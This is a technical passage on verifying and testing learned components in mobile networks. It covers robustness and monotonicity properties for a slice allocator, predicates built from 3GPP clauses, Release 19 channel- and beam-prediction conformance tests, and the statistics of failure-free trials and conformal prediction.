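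The range should also include conditions that are not inputs, such as the type of cell, the number of slices and the version of the software that computes the measurements. Outside the range, the operator needs a different requirement, for example that the system switches to a fixed allocation.

### Point properties and symbolic properties

A point property describes behaviour around one chosen input. Earlier work checked such properties for the video-streaming component Pensieve. One required Pensieve not to choose its highest bitrate when the playback buffer holds at most one segment and recent throughput has a specified low value. For the slice allocator, an assessor could take a recorded busy-hour state in which it assigns 12 blocks, and require it to assign between 10 and 14 blocks for every input within 0.01 of that state.

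Point properties are usually quick to check and easy to discuss with network engineers. But each covers only a small neighbourhood, and without a list of correct allocations, an expert has to choose every point.

A symbolic property leaves the input as a variable and makes a claim about every state in a range. It avoids the need for correct answers by comparing two runs of the same component. Let π(x) be the number of blocks that the allocator assigns in state x, and let s be a change to the inputs. The general form that Zangooei and colleagues use is:

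for every x in the range X, and every s with lᵢ ≤ sᵢ ≤ uᵢ: f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d

The bounds lᵢ and uᵢ limit how far each input may move. The function f compares the two outputs, and d is the largest acceptable value of f. The assessor should say whether x + s has to stay within the range, because adding 0.01 to an input of 0.998 gives 1.008, which the scaling may never produce.

Robustness means that small changes in the inputs cause no large change in the output. Let every input move by up to ε in either direction, and let f be the size of the difference:

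|π(x) − π(x + s)| ≤ d, whenever −ε ≤ sᵢ ≤ ε for every input i

Monotonicity means that the output moves in the expected direction when one input changes. If the output should rise with input i, let only that input increase, by at most ε, and let f measure any fall:

π(x) − π(x + s) ≤ d, whenever 0 ≤ sᵢ ≤ ε and every other change is zero

If the output should fall as the input rises, the order of subtraction is reversed. In the table, y is the allocation before the change and z is the allocation after it. The last three properties come from Zangooei and colleagues, who set ε to 0.01 and, for the 30-level allocator, d to 16. The first is an added requirement that an operator would probably want.

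| Requirement for the slice allocator | Permitted change | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| More service-level violations must not lead to fewer blocks | Violation ratio rises by up to ε | y − z ≤ d |
| A poorer signal must not lead to fewer blocks | Signal quality falls by up to ε | y − z ≤ d |
| More demand from other slices must not lead to more blocks | Other slices' demand rises by up to ε | z − y ≤ d |
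| Measurement noise must not cause a large change | Every input moves by up to ε either way | \|y − z\| ≤ d |

If the tolerance d is 0, a monotonicity property that holds over small steps also holds over large ones, because a large step is a chain of small steps. If d is 16, the tolerances add up along the chain. The allocation could fall from 29 blocks to 13 after one small drop in signal quality and from 13 to 0 after the next, so a total drop of 0.02 in signal quality could remove the whole allocation without violating the property. An operator can rule this out by adding a second property with a larger ε and a limit on the total fall.

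An assessor can also use the general form to check where the component and a trusted rule-based allocator disagree by more than d blocks, by replacing one of the two runs with that allocator. The property can let several inputs change together, as loss and delay do in a congested network. If a component chooses actions at random, the property can compare its average actions. Aurora draws its rate change from a bell curve, so Zangooei and colleagues count a reversal only if the centre of the curve moves from at least 0.25 to −0.25 or below.

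### Turning a clause of a standard into a predicate

Standards contain some conditions precise enough to run as code. A predicate is a function that returns true or false, and Jiang and colleagues build a library of predicates from 3GPP clauses to use in auditing language models. Their main example is event A3 in TS 36.331, the radio control specification for 4G. The event occurs when a neighbouring cell becomes better than the serving cell by a set margin:

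Mn + Ofn + Ocn − Hys > Mp + Ofp + Ocp + Off

3GPP's *5.5 Measurements*, the clause of TS 36.331 that contains the event, defines the terms. Mn and Mp are the measurements of the neighbouring and serving cells, in dBm if the phone measures received power. Ofn and Ofp are offsets for each cell's frequency, and Ocn and Ocp are offsets for the individual cells. Hys is the hysteresis, a margin against brief fluctuations, and Off is the offset for this event. As a program, the condition takes two lines:

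```
def a3_enter(Mn, Mp, Hys, Off, Ofn=0, Ocn=0, Ofp=0, Ocp=0):
    return Mn + Ofn + Ocn - Hys > Mp + Ofp + Ocp + Off
```

If the serving cell is at −98 dBm, the hysteresis is 1 dB, the event offset is 3 dB and all other offsets are zero, the right-hand side is −98 + 3 = −95 dBm.

| Neighbour (dBm) | Left-hand side | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −95 | −95 − 1 = −96 | −96 > −95 | False |
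| −94 | −94 − 1 = −95 | −95 > −95 | False |
| −93 | −93 − 1 = −94 | −94 > −95 | True |

In the first row, the neighbour is 3 dB stronger than the serving cell. This does not meet the condition, because the hysteresis adds to the 3 dB offset and raises the requirement to more than 4 dB. The middle row shows why the assessor must copy the inequality sign exactly.

A separate condition ends the event, which adds the hysteresis to the neighbour's side instead of subtracting it. With these numbers, the event ends when the neighbour falls below −96 dBm. Between −96 and −94 dBm neither condition is true, so checking whether the event is active requires earlier measurements as well as the current one.

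The entering condition must also hold for every filtered measurement during a configured period, called the time to trigger. The phone then sends a measurement report. The clause does not require a handover at that point, because the network makes that decision. Jiang and colleagues go further in their audit, saying a function should decide to hand over whenever A3 holds. An operator may adopt that rule as its own policy, but should not record it as a 3GPP requirement.

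The values used in a conformance test determine how much of a predicate the test exercises. In its 5G handover test, 3GPP sets the offset at 3 dB, the hysteresis at zero and the time to trigger at 640 milliseconds. The serving cell transmits at −85 dBm while the neighbour changes from −91 to −79 dBm, so the condition goes from clearly false to clearly true. These wide margins suit a test of the handover procedure, since phones measure power imperfectly, but a phone that wrongly applied a 5 dB offset would pass. To check the threshold itself, a tester would need values just above and below it, with an allowance for measurement error.

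Some clauses are harder to convert into predicates. Jiang and colleagues note that procedures such as conditional handover depend on earlier messages, so predicates for them need a formal model of the procedure and must track its state. Whoever writes a predicate should record the clause and version it came from, because a later release may change the condition.

### Properties over time

Robustness and monotonicity concern single decisions, but many requirements concern sequences of decisions. In verification, safety properties forbid bad states, which need not involve physical danger. For example, no slice may remain in breach for ten consecutive decisions while free blocks are available. Liveness properties require the system to reach a good state eventually. For example, after a surge in demand, the slice must eventually return to its agreed performance.

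No finite test can disprove that service will "eventually" recover, because recovery might come just after the test ends. Adding a deadline, such as "within 20 decisions", makes failure observable, and an operator usually has a deadline in mind anyway. The property also needs to include its assumptions, since no allocator can restore service when the cell has too few blocks. For example, it might apply only while at least 20 blocks are available and total demand stays below an agreed level.

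To check a sequence of steps, the assessor needs a model of how the network responds. Each allocation affects the next queue lengths and violation ratio, which become part of the allocator's next input. New traffic, which the allocator does not control, also affects them. If the model leaves out a possible response, a proof over many steps may not apply to the real network. Single-step properties don't need such a model, because they cover every state in the range however the network reached it.

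Researchers have checked sequences of decisions made by small learned controllers. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies bounded model checking, which examines all runs up to a fixed length, to Aurora, Pensieve and the computing-job scheduler DeepRM. For Aurora and Pensieve, it also uses k-induction, which can extend a result to runs of any length.

### How specifications go wrong

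*A Technical Framework For Formally Verifying AI Models Supporting 6G Network Functions* (Mahmud, Baby and colleagues, 2025) proposes certificates stating that a model's input and output behaviour conforms to a specification. The value of such a certificate depends on how well the specification describes the expected behaviour.

A property can be so strict that no good policy satisfies it. Suppose an assessor requires robustness with d = 0, so that small changes in the inputs never change the allocation. Any allocator that gives 10 blocks in one state and 11 in another must switch somewhere between them, and two nearly identical inputs on either side of the switch will violate the property. Over a continuous range of inputs, only an allocator with a constant output can pass. Since allocations are whole numbers, d must be at least 1, and a sensible value depends on how large a sudden change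 the slice's users can tolerate.

The opposite mistake is to accept a set of properties that a useless policy satisfies. For example, any constant allocation meets all four conditions in the table of requirements. Testing the properties on deliberately bad allocators can reveal such gaps. These could include one that always allocates zero, one that always allocates the maximum, and one that ignores the violation ratio. If a bad allocator satisfies every property, the set needs another, such as a minimum allocation for an active slice or a limit on the total across slices.

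A missing property is harder to notice because every check still passes. None of the three allocator properties that Zangooei and colleagues studied concerns the violation ratio, so an allocator could reduce a slice's share as its service deteriorated and still satisfy them all. Engineers can find missing properties by going through each clause of the service-level agreement and each past incident, and asking which property would have caught the problem. This is slow but effective. Zangooei and colleagues suggest finding candidate properties automatically from inputs that consistently push the model's decisions in one direction. This would save work, but the candidates would describe what the model does, which may be wrong, so an engineer would still have to decide which direction is correct.

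Properties can also conflict. Suppose one property allows at most 2 blocks when a slice's demand input is below 0.05, and another requires at least 20 when it is 0.05 or higher. Demand of 0.049 and 0.051 must then produce allocations at least 18 blocks apart, which violates robustness with ε = 0.01 and d = 16. No allocator can satisfy all three properties, however its supplier trains it. Similarly, guaranteeing five blocks to each of seven slices takes 35 blocks, which is impossible if the cell has only 30. The assessor can find both conflicts on paper before testing any model, but the operator has to decide which requirement to relax.

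Small errors in notation can change what a check means. For an output that should rise with its input, Zangooei and colleagues write the comparison as z − y. In their general form, this limits rises and allows any fall, though their Aurora property has the correct order. They also define a violation as a change of more than d, but with d = 8 they count a change from 9 blocks to 1 as a violation, although it is exactly 8. To catch such errors, the assessor can work through one example that should pass, one that should fail and one exactly on the boundary before running the full check.

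## Testing a sealed device or function

Even if a supplier discloses nothing about how a product works, an assessor can send signals into the finished product and measure the output. For learned components, this kind of testing is most developed in phones. A phone's modem may contain a model that predicts how the radio channel will change or which antenna beam will be strongest, and the laboratory testing the phone cannot inspect that model. RAN4, the 3GPP working group that sets radio performance requirements, has been developing tests for these models as part of Release 19 of the 5G standards.

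### The test bench

3GPP divides the test bench into test equipment and the device under test. In the test equipment, a controller sets up the test, a signal generator produces the radio signals, and a verification block compares the result with the requirement. The device's model turns the signals it receives into a prediction. Both the test equipment and the device can also handle life-cycle management, the commands that activate, deactivate or switch a model. The supplier trains the model beforehand, so it does not learn during the test.

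This layout suits a one-sided model, which runs entirely in the phone or entirely in the network. A two-sided model has one half in the phone and the other in the base station, so the test equipment must run its own model to supply the missing half.

3GPP says it wants to avoid a device that can "pass the test but perform poorly in the field". Most of the group's disagreements are about how much effort to put into making the tests realistic enough to prevent this.

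### A channel-prediction test, step by step

A base station with many antennas steers its signal using a precoder, a set of weights with one for each antenna. The phone measures reference signals and reports which precoder would suit it best, but the report goes out of date as the phone moves. The conventional method, sample and hold, keeps using the latest report until the next one arrives. A learned predictor instead forecasts what the channel will be when the base station transmits. 3GPP's *38.300 v19.3.0* supports only prediction over time, by a model in the phone.

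The phone maker OPPO proposed a sequence for the test, recorded in 3GPP's *Topic Summary for [117][112] R19 AI for air interface* (2025):

1. The test equipment sends reference signals during an observation window.
2. The phone measures the channel.
3. The phone's model predicts the channel for a later window.
4. The phone reports the prediction, in the form of a recommended precoder.
5. The test equipment transmits data using that precoder.
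6. The test equipment calculates a ratio, γ, to judge performance.

3GPP's *CR to Introduce PMI reporting requirements with CSI Prediction* (2025), a proposed change to the specification, defines the ratio as

γ = t_pred / t_rnd

Here t_pred is 90% of the maximum throughput. The link reaches t_pred at some signal-to-noise ratio when the test equipment follows the phone's reports. The test equipment then measures t_rnd at the same ratio, using random precoders.

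Suppose the maximum is 100 Mbit/s and the required γ is 2.2. Phone A reaches 90 Mbit/s at 8 dB, where random precoding gives 36 Mbit/s, so γ = 90/36 = 2.5 and the phone passes. Phone B predicts less accurately and needs 10 dB to reach 90 Mbit/s. Random precoding gives 45 Mbit/s at 10 dB, so γ = 90/45 = 2.0 and the phone fails. The numerator is always 90% of the maximum, so a phone that predicts better scores higher because it reaches that rate at a weaker signal, where random precoding gives less.

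The test does not score how closely the prediction resembles the true channel, although 3GPP considered doing so. The usual measure is squared generalised cosine similarity. For a single data stream in one part of the band, it is

S = |v̂ᴴv|² / (‖v̂‖² ‖v‖²)

where v is the best precoder for the true channel, v̂ is the predicted one, and ᴴ stands for the conjugate transpose. Identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones score 0. If v = (1, 0) and v̂ = (0.8, 0.6), the similarity is 0.64.

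Two results in 3GPP's *Topic summary for [116bis][112] R19 AI for air interface* (2025) count against using similarity as a pass mark. Ericsson found that higher similarity did not always bring higher throughput than the conventional method. OPPO found that the similarity score depended heavily on the reference. The score dropped sharply when OPPO compared the phone's compressed report with the raw channel, but much less when it compressed both. Throughput does not depend on this choice of reference and is closer to what a user notices.

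### Non-learned performance as the baseline

Where an existing method has a requirement, 3GPP uses that method's performance as the baseline. This protects users from a learned feature that performs worse than the one it replaces. The baseline is harder to apply in conditions the old test did not cover, and 3GPP acknowledges that it may need further study there.

Companies' simulations of channel prediction gave different results, so delegates considered setting the pass mark by discarding outliers and averaging the rest, or by building a common reference data set. According to 3GPP's November summary, they agreed instead to base it on the worst simulation result, outliers included, provided that result was no worse than the sample-and-hold baseline. 3GPP's *WF on requirements for AI/ML air interface normative work* (2026) records the minimum they set in February 2026 as 2.2.

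The pass mark of 2.2 is modest. The chip maker MediaTek had reported ratios between 3.0 and 3.6 in its own simulations, while OPPO had proposed 1.8, the value of an existing requirement for predicted precoders. The ratio test is older than learned prediction. iTecSpec's *6.3.3 4RX requirements*, a copy of part of the phone test specification, includes a conventional case with a minimum of 1.3. These minimums apply to different antennas and signals, so 2.2 is not necessarily stricter than 1.3.

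The test never compares the predictor with sample and hold. Because γ measures the gain over random precoding, not the gain from learning, a phone with its predictor switched off would pass if its conventional reports reached a γ of 2.2. This may not matter to a regulator, but it should matter to an operator paying for prediction. The change request ties the new requirement to a configuration parameter that turns prediction on, so a laboratory can run the same channel with the parameter on and off and compare throughput. Companies' simulations suggest the comparison is worth making. In 3GPP's summary, Apple reports gains over the conventional codebook of more than 20% when uplink and downlink use separate frequencies, and more than 10% when they share one. Ericsson, using a channel with longer echoes, found a gain in only one of the antenna and duplex arrangements it tried.

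### Static conditions, channel models and generalisation

3GPP calls a test static if the channel model and signal-to-noise settings stay the same throughout, even though the simulated signal still fades from moment to moment. Static tests are the default, and each use of changing conditions needs a justification.

The case for static tests is mostly practical. Failures are easier to reproduce, and different laboratories are more likely to reach the same verdict. Samsung asked how a test bench would change parameters mid-test, and Huawei saw no need to do so. However, static tests don't cover transitions. A phone may predict well indoors and on the street but badly for a few seconds as its owner walks outside.

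To test generalisation, 3GPP therefore keeps the phone's configuration the same and repeats the test in different static conditions. It considered varying several conditions, including the base station's antenna layout, carrier frequency, speed, bandwidth, signal-to-noise ratio and whether the phone is indoors, but finally chose a much narrower set.

Release 19 uses tapped-delay-line (TDL) models, which represent the channel as a set of echoes with given delays and strengths. The main test uses TDL-A with a delay spread of 30 nanoseconds, and the generalisation test uses TDL-C with 300 nanoseconds. These spreads correspond to path differences of roughly 9 and 90 metres. Clustered-delay-line (CDL) models also describe the directions from which echoes arrive, which makes them more realistic when there are many antennas. Samsung questioned whether laboratories could run CDL models repeatably,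 Huawei opposed them for this test, and China Mobile preferred to wait for a later release. MediaTek did not want to use different channel models for generalisation.

Both Release 19 channels have a Doppler frequency, a measure of how fast the channel changes, of 20 Hz. At a carrier frequency of 3.5 GHz, this corresponds to about 6 km/h, a brisk walk. In 3GPP's October summary, MediaTek reports no gain from prediction at 50 Hz, or about 15 km/h, and proposes setting no requirement at that frequency.

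The phone maker vivo's evaluations show why speed matters more than a second set of echoes:

| Training data | Score at 20 Hz | Score at 50 Hz | Score at 100 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Doppler frequency as the test | 0.993 | 0.902 | 0.298 |
| All three frequencies mixed | 0.994 | 0.907 | 0.296 |

The model trained specifically for 100 Hz, about 31 km/h, did no better at that speed than the mixed one, so the low score there was not a failure to generalise. This result suggests that the channel was too hard for this kind of model to predict. An assessor who sees poor results in a new condition should check whether any method does well there before blaming the training data. The operator may do best to switch prediction off above a certain speed.

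### Activation, fallback and the phone's own monitoring

3GPP listed activation, deactivation, switching and fallback as candidates for requirements, along with the delays and interruptions they cause. It kept few of them for channel prediction. Delegates agreed in October 2025 not to specify an activation requirement, on the understanding that a phone must be ready to start measuring once it has confirmed its new configuration. 3GPP's *WF on [116bis][112] R19 AI for air interface* (2025) rules out a requirement on monitoring delay.

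The February 2026 agreements contain no test of how quickly a phone deactivates a predictor or falls back to conventional reports. In 3GPP's April 2025 discussions, one company proposed defining no deactivation delay for beam prediction. An operator whose fallback plan depends on a fast switch has to time the switch separately, for example by sending the deactivation command during a data transfer and measuring how long throughput stays low.

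The accuracy of monitoring was more contentious. In service, a phone can report two similarity scores, one comparing its prediction with the channel it later measured and the other comparing the sample-and-hold estimate with the same measurement. If the prediction scores lower, the network has reason to stop using it. But the phone calculates both scores itself, and Qualcomm and Ericsson argued that test equipment cannot verify them.

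Apple and Nokia proposed a consistency test that holds the radio conditions constant and checks that the reported values stay close together. Apple's version required 90% of them to fall within a tolerance. A phone that always reported 0.95 would pass this test, and it would also pass Qualcomm's, which required the average reported similarity to exceed a threshold. Ericsson's proposed test was harder to pass without a useful monitor, because it included one case in which prediction works and another in which it does not, and a useful monitor must report a lower score in the second case.

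In the end, 3GPP did not specify an accuracy metric for monitoring in Release 19. Operators can still collect accuracy scores, but they should not treat a high score as independent evidence until they compare it with throughput.

### How a device can pass and still perform poorly

When a device passes a test but performs badly in use, the most common reason is that it is used in conditions the test didn't cover. A phone that passes at walking pace on two simulated channels may predict the channel badly on a bus, and no Release 19 channel-prediction test would show it.

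A supplier can also train towards the test without cheating, because 3GPP publishes its channel models and the supplier can generate as many TDL-A and TDL-C examples as it likes. 3GPP starts with synthetic channels but allows field data to be used to judge whether those channels are reliable enough for models trained on real measurements. An operator can go further by recording channels in its own cells and withholding some of the recordings from suppliers until the test.

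Tests of beam prediction allow more direct shortcuts. In the planned test, the phone measures 8 of the base station's beams and predicts which of 32 will be strongest. Qualcomm warned in 3GPP's November summary that, under some metrics, a phone could pass without measuring anything if the test equipment did not randomise how it transmits its beams. The phone could learn the order once and repeat it. Xiaomi objected to a design in which the phone reports both its prediction and the "true" best beam, because a phone could make the two agree.

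Randomising the test stops a device from passing with memorised answers, but the test bench limits how much can be randomised. The phone sits in a chamber with a few antennas around it. MediaTek noted that turning the phone takes about a second, which is too slow to imitate movement during a measurement. 3GPP decided in February to keep the phone still within each run, turn it between runs and combine the results. 3GPP's *Rel-19 AI/ML ad-hoc meeting minutes* (2026) records that Apple doubted this would provide enough variety.

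The chamber also needs a simplified channel model. By February, only one company had submitted a comparison with the original model. One option was to accept the simplified model on the grounds that, although a phone could perform better on it than in the field, the difference was acceptable. Nokia had argued earlier that removing groups of echoes could make the model represent a different type of urban environment, or one that doesn't exist.

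A loose pass mark can make even a realistic test uninformative. One metric for beam prediction counts a prediction as correct if the chosen beam is within x dB of the strongest. If x were 10 dB, a phone could lose nine-tenths of the available signal power on every prediction and still score 100%. Several companies warned that a large x would remove much of the feature's value. Ericsson suggested 1 dB as a starting point.

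Ericsson and Qualcomm delegates agreed that the planned test for phones that estimate their own position with a model measures delay, not accuracy. A phone could therefore pass the test while reporting the wrong position, as long as it reports quickly enough.

### Two-sided models and the missing half

A phone can save capacity by compressing its description of the channel before sending it. *Demonstrating Interoperable Channel State Feedback Compression with Machine Learning* (2025) explains the learned version, in which the phone's encoder produces a short string of bits that only a compatible decoder can turn back into channel information. A laboratory can judge the phone only by decoding the bits, so the result depends on the decoder as well as the phone.

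3GPP compared four sources for the test decoder. Some entries below are based on its comparison, and others on the interests of the supplier involved.

| Source of the decoder | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the phone or its chip | Little to standardise, and no training by the laboratory | The maker can match the decoder to its own encoder, so a pass says little about other companies' base stations |
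| Infrastructure vendor | Can resemble a decoder in real use | Laboratories must handle several decoders and confirm that each is good enough for a sound phone to pass |
| Full specification by 3GPP | Every phone faces the same decoder, with no confidential parts | Most work to standardise, and the decoder may resemble none in the field |
| Test-equipment vendor, following a specification | One decoder per vendor, without help from phone makers | Different vendors' decoders may give the same phone different results |

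To find out whether a common decoder was feasible, companies exchanged models and data. They froze a decoder, trained their own encoders to work with it, and compared the similarity scores. When both the decoders and the encoders came from companies' separate data sets, scores varied by as much as 30 to 50%. The companies then trained a decoder on a mixture of five companies' data:

| Data for training the encoder | Data for the test | Variation around the average score |
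|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Mixed | −2% to +1.4% |
| Company's own | Mixed | About ±4% |
| Company's own | Company's own | About −40% to +13% |

Without outliers, the last range falls to single figures but is still the widest. All the companies generated their data from the same written assumptions, so a specification that lists only assumptions is not precise enough. A low score on such a bench may reflect a mismatch between data sets rather than a poor encoder.

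The decoder can also work better with some phone designs than others. When it was trained alongside a complex encoder, simpler encoders of two common network types mostly worked with it, but many companies found that the simplest type lost performance. Most companies found that training the decoder with several kinds of encoder helped. Without this training, a simple encoder could fail the test even if it would work well with a base station designed for it.

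3GPP found that decoders from test-equipment vendors can work if the specification fixes their full structure and every vendor trains on the same data. Under those conditions, scores stayed within about 1.5% of the average. *ML-based CSI-RS feedback enhancements*, from the equipment maker Rohde & Schwarz, shows that building such a decoder is practical. It describes one the company designed for its own tester and ran with Qualcomm. This is a vendor's account of a collaboration, so it does not establish that a test house could build a suitable decoder from a specification alone.

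### What 3GPP settled in 2026

Two-sided compression moved from study to specification work for Release 20, according to 3GPP's *FL summary 1 on CSI compression via two-sided model* (2026). By May, 3GPP had agreed on much of what the training data will contain. The data will cover up to four parallel data streams, but performance requirements will cover only two. 3GPP had not decided the size and structure of the models, and asked companies to bring more results to a later meeting.

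The one-sided functions were further along:

| Function | Agreed | Left out or still open |
|---|---|---|
| Channel prediction | Minimum γ of 2.2, with TDL-A and TDL-C tests at 20 Hz | No activation requirement and no monitoring delay or accuracy requirement in Release 19 |
| Beam prediction | 8 measured beams, 32 candidates, phone turned between runs | Channel model and accuracy limits open in February; no test of prediction over time |
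| Positioning by the phone's model | Test of reporting delay | No accuracy test; no delay requirement for monitoring |

A working-group agreement is not binding until 3GPP approves a change to a specification. The radio resource management specification already contained delay requirements for beam prediction and positioning by February 2026, when 3GPP delegates were correcting the relevant clauses. For channel prediction, the November 2025 change request to TS 38.101-4, the specification of minimum phone performance, defines γ but gives no minimum value. The figure of 2.2 comes from the later working-group agreement, so anyone citing it in a contract should first check that it appears in the current TS 38.101-4. The detailed laboratory procedure belongs in a companion document, TS 38.521-4.

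### Testing a network function: the slice allocator and a beam selector

None of these tests applies to the slice allocator, but a similar bench works well for it. A traffic generator and a simulated cell replace the signal generator, and the RIC hosts the sealed allocator. The test equipment records service-level violations and blocks used. A rule-based allocator then handles the same traffic, giving a direct comparison that the γ test lacks. To test generalisation, the assessor can repeat the run with a different number of users, a different mix of slices and a cell that the supplier has never seen. Conditions should change midway through at least one run, because an allocator's decisions affect the queues it must handle next.

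The O-RAN Alliance, the industry body that specifies Open RAN, described an early method for examining a learned network function in a 2024 research report. The report's worked example is beam selection, with checks for class imbalance, spatial bias and overfitting, an adversarial test, and an entropy test on shifted data. The numbers below are invented to show how such checks work on a selector with 64 beams.

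**Class imbalance** means that some answers are much more common than others, so overall accuracy can hide poor performance on the less common ones. Suppose 4 of 64 beams serve 70% of phones, and a selector is right 95% of the time for those phones and 40% of the time for the rest. Its overall accuracy is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 40% = 78.5%. If those rates apply to each beam, its average accuracy across beams is only (4 × 95% + 60 × 40%) / 64, or about 43%.

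The assessor can reveal spatial bias by plotting errors on a map. If the supplier collected its data by driving along main roads, the selector may work there and fail in courtyards. Overall accuracy could look acceptable while the same residents receive poor service every day, so the operator needs a minimum accuracy for each area.

A selector has overfitted if it has learned details of its training data that do not recur elsewhere. The usual sign is that it is much more accurate on that data than on new data, such as 98% against 80%. Measurements taken a second apart on the same street are nearly identical, so splitting them at random between training and testing can hide this gap. Holding back whole streets or days for testing is safer. An assessor without the training data can compare the supplier's claimed accuracy with results on fresh measurements, though a gap might also mean that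 the new area is harder.

In the adversarial test, the assessor looks for a small input change that causes a large error. If raising one beam's reported strength by 1 dB makes the selector choose a beam 10 dB weaker than the best, the decision is fragile. Random noise might take a very long time to produce that change. The result does not show how often the error will occur in service or whether an attacker could cause it.

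Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability across the possible answers:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

With four candidate beams, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.24 bits, while 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give 1.85 bits. The assessor runs the selector on familiar data and then on shifted data, such as data from a district with taller buildings. If accuracy falls and entropy rises, the operator can use high entropy as a signal to measure more beams or return to a conventional search. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60% but entropy stays near 0.24 bits, the selector remains highly confident despite making more errors, and its probabilities give no warning of them. The test cannot be run on a sealed device that reports only its chosen beam, because it requires the probabilities.

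## Estimating failure rates and searching for worst cases

An allocator that fails once in every 1,000 decisions on average still has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 trials without a failure. A report of failure-free tests therefore needs to state which failure rates the results rule out and with what confidence. Even then, random trials give little information about how bad a failure could be, because they seldom reach the rare conditions in which a learned component does worst, so testers need to search for those conditions deliberately.

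### What a run of passed tests proves

Let p be the probability that the component fails in one trial, where a trial is one decision under conditions drawn at random from those it will meet in service. If the trials are independent, the chance that all n of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The assessor wants this chance to be small for any component that is not good enough, so sets a limit α:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

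Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(α). Dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative, reverses the inequality, so the smallest sufficient number of trials is

n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. To support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the assessor needs −2.9957 / −0.0010005 = 2,994.2, or 2,995 trials without a failure. Supporting a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes 299,572 trials without a failure, or about three and a half days at one decision a second. Dividing 3 by the target rate gives nearly the same answers.

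The 95% describes the test procedure. A component with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher has at most a 5% chance of passing, but this does not mean that a component that passed has a 95% probability of being good. The test can also reject good components. One with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the permitted rate, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials.

If the plan allows one failure, the assessor has to add the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none:

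(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ α

| Failures allowed | Trials for 1 in 1,000 | Trials for 1 in 100,000 | Time for 1 in 100,000 at one decision a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 299,572 | 3.5 days |
| 1 | 4,742 | about 474,000 | 5.5 days |
| 2 | about 6,300 | about 630,000 | 7.3 days |

The assessor must choose the row before testing starts. Suppose a supplier plans for 2,995 clean trials, sees one failure and then asks to continue to 4,742. Allowing this would give a component with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 decisions a second chance to pass, raising its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. If the supplier retrains the model to remove the failure, the trial count restarts at zero, because the earlier trials tested a different model.

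### Why successive decisions are not independent trials

Queues, users' positions and radio conditions change little in a second. An allocator that copes at 18:00:00 will probably cope at 18:00:01, so the later decision adds little information. Each decision also affects later ones through the queues it leaves behind, so the trials are not independent. Three and a half days of live traffic contain 299,572 decisions but only three or four evening peaks.

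A common approximation treats n correlated trials as equivalent to n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between neighbouring trials. It assumes that correlation fades steadily as trials get further apart. With ρ = 0.99, the 299,572 decisions are equivalent to about 1,500 independent ones. That is enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 500, but not that it is below 1 in 100,000.

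A safer approach is to use longer trials, such as an hour of operation, and choose the cell, day and traffic mix afresh for each one. Then 2,995 hours without a failure support the claim that fewer than 1 hour in 1,000 contains a failure. One allocator running in real time would need 125 days for this, but 100 simulated cells with separately generated traffic would need 30 hours.

The test sample also has to resemble the conditions the system will meet in service. *Lifecycle Management of Trustworthy AI Models in 6G Networks* (Parra-Ullauri, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) advises assessors compiling a test set to consider its bias, coverage of the input space, sampling density, class balance and size. If an allocator spends 1% of its working hours serving football crowds but the test set includes none of those hours, running more trials from that test set won't show how well it handles them.

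### The limit on demonstrating very high reliability

The number of trials needed grows in proportion to the reliability claimed, which makes the strictest claims impractical to test. Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument for life-critical systems in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The strict end of SIL 4 in IEC 61508 is 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. Demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence requires about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 342 years. Butler and Finelli also rejected combining several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates, because this is valid only if the programs fail independently, and showing that they do would take just as much testing.

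Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. An assessor who starts with no useful knowledge of a system, and then sees it run for some period without failure, should give it only a 50% chance of running for another period of the same length without failure, whether that period is ten hours or ten years.

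Both papers concern conventional software, but their arithmetic applies however the component was produced. Testing cannot establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour for either a learned controller or a hand-written one, so it would be unfair to reject the learned controller for that reason. The two differ in what other evidence is available, because a reviewer can also trace the logic of hand-written code.

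Most network functions don't need such strict targets. An operator can test a service-level target of 1 bad decision in 100,000, provided the trials are close to independent. A cooling controller with a protective role is closer to the limit of what testing can demonstrate. Showing that it meets the SIL 1 maximum of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour takes about 300,000 hours of operation, which is 34 years for one installation or four months for a hundred.

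### Conformal prediction: a margin for error from past errors

Some learned components produce a forecast, such as the signal strength a phone will receive, and the operator needs to know how wrong it may be. Because the model's own confidence can be misplaced, conformal prediction turns a record of past errors into a margin around each new forecast. It needs only the model's inputs and outputs, and it makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. The procedure has four steps:

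1. Collect N cases that played no part in training, each with the model's forecast and the true value.
2. Calculate the size of each error and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, and find the error in position k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For each new case, report the forecast plus or minus q.

The guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. The new case's error is then equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the combined ranking, so it falls within q with probability at least 1 − α. Independent cases from one fixed source are exchangeable. The condition fails when errors collected on quiet nights are applied to busy evenings, or when the network has drifted since the errors were collected.

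Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Hoc Conformal Prediction for Reliable Wireless Communications*, cite uses in signal demodulation, beamforming and network control. They also note that the probability is taken over both the calibration data and the new case. Because it is an average, it can hide conditions in which the margin fails more often. If a tenth of the hours are busy, a margin that holds 99% of the time in quiet hours and 60% of the time in busy hours still holds 95% of the time overall.

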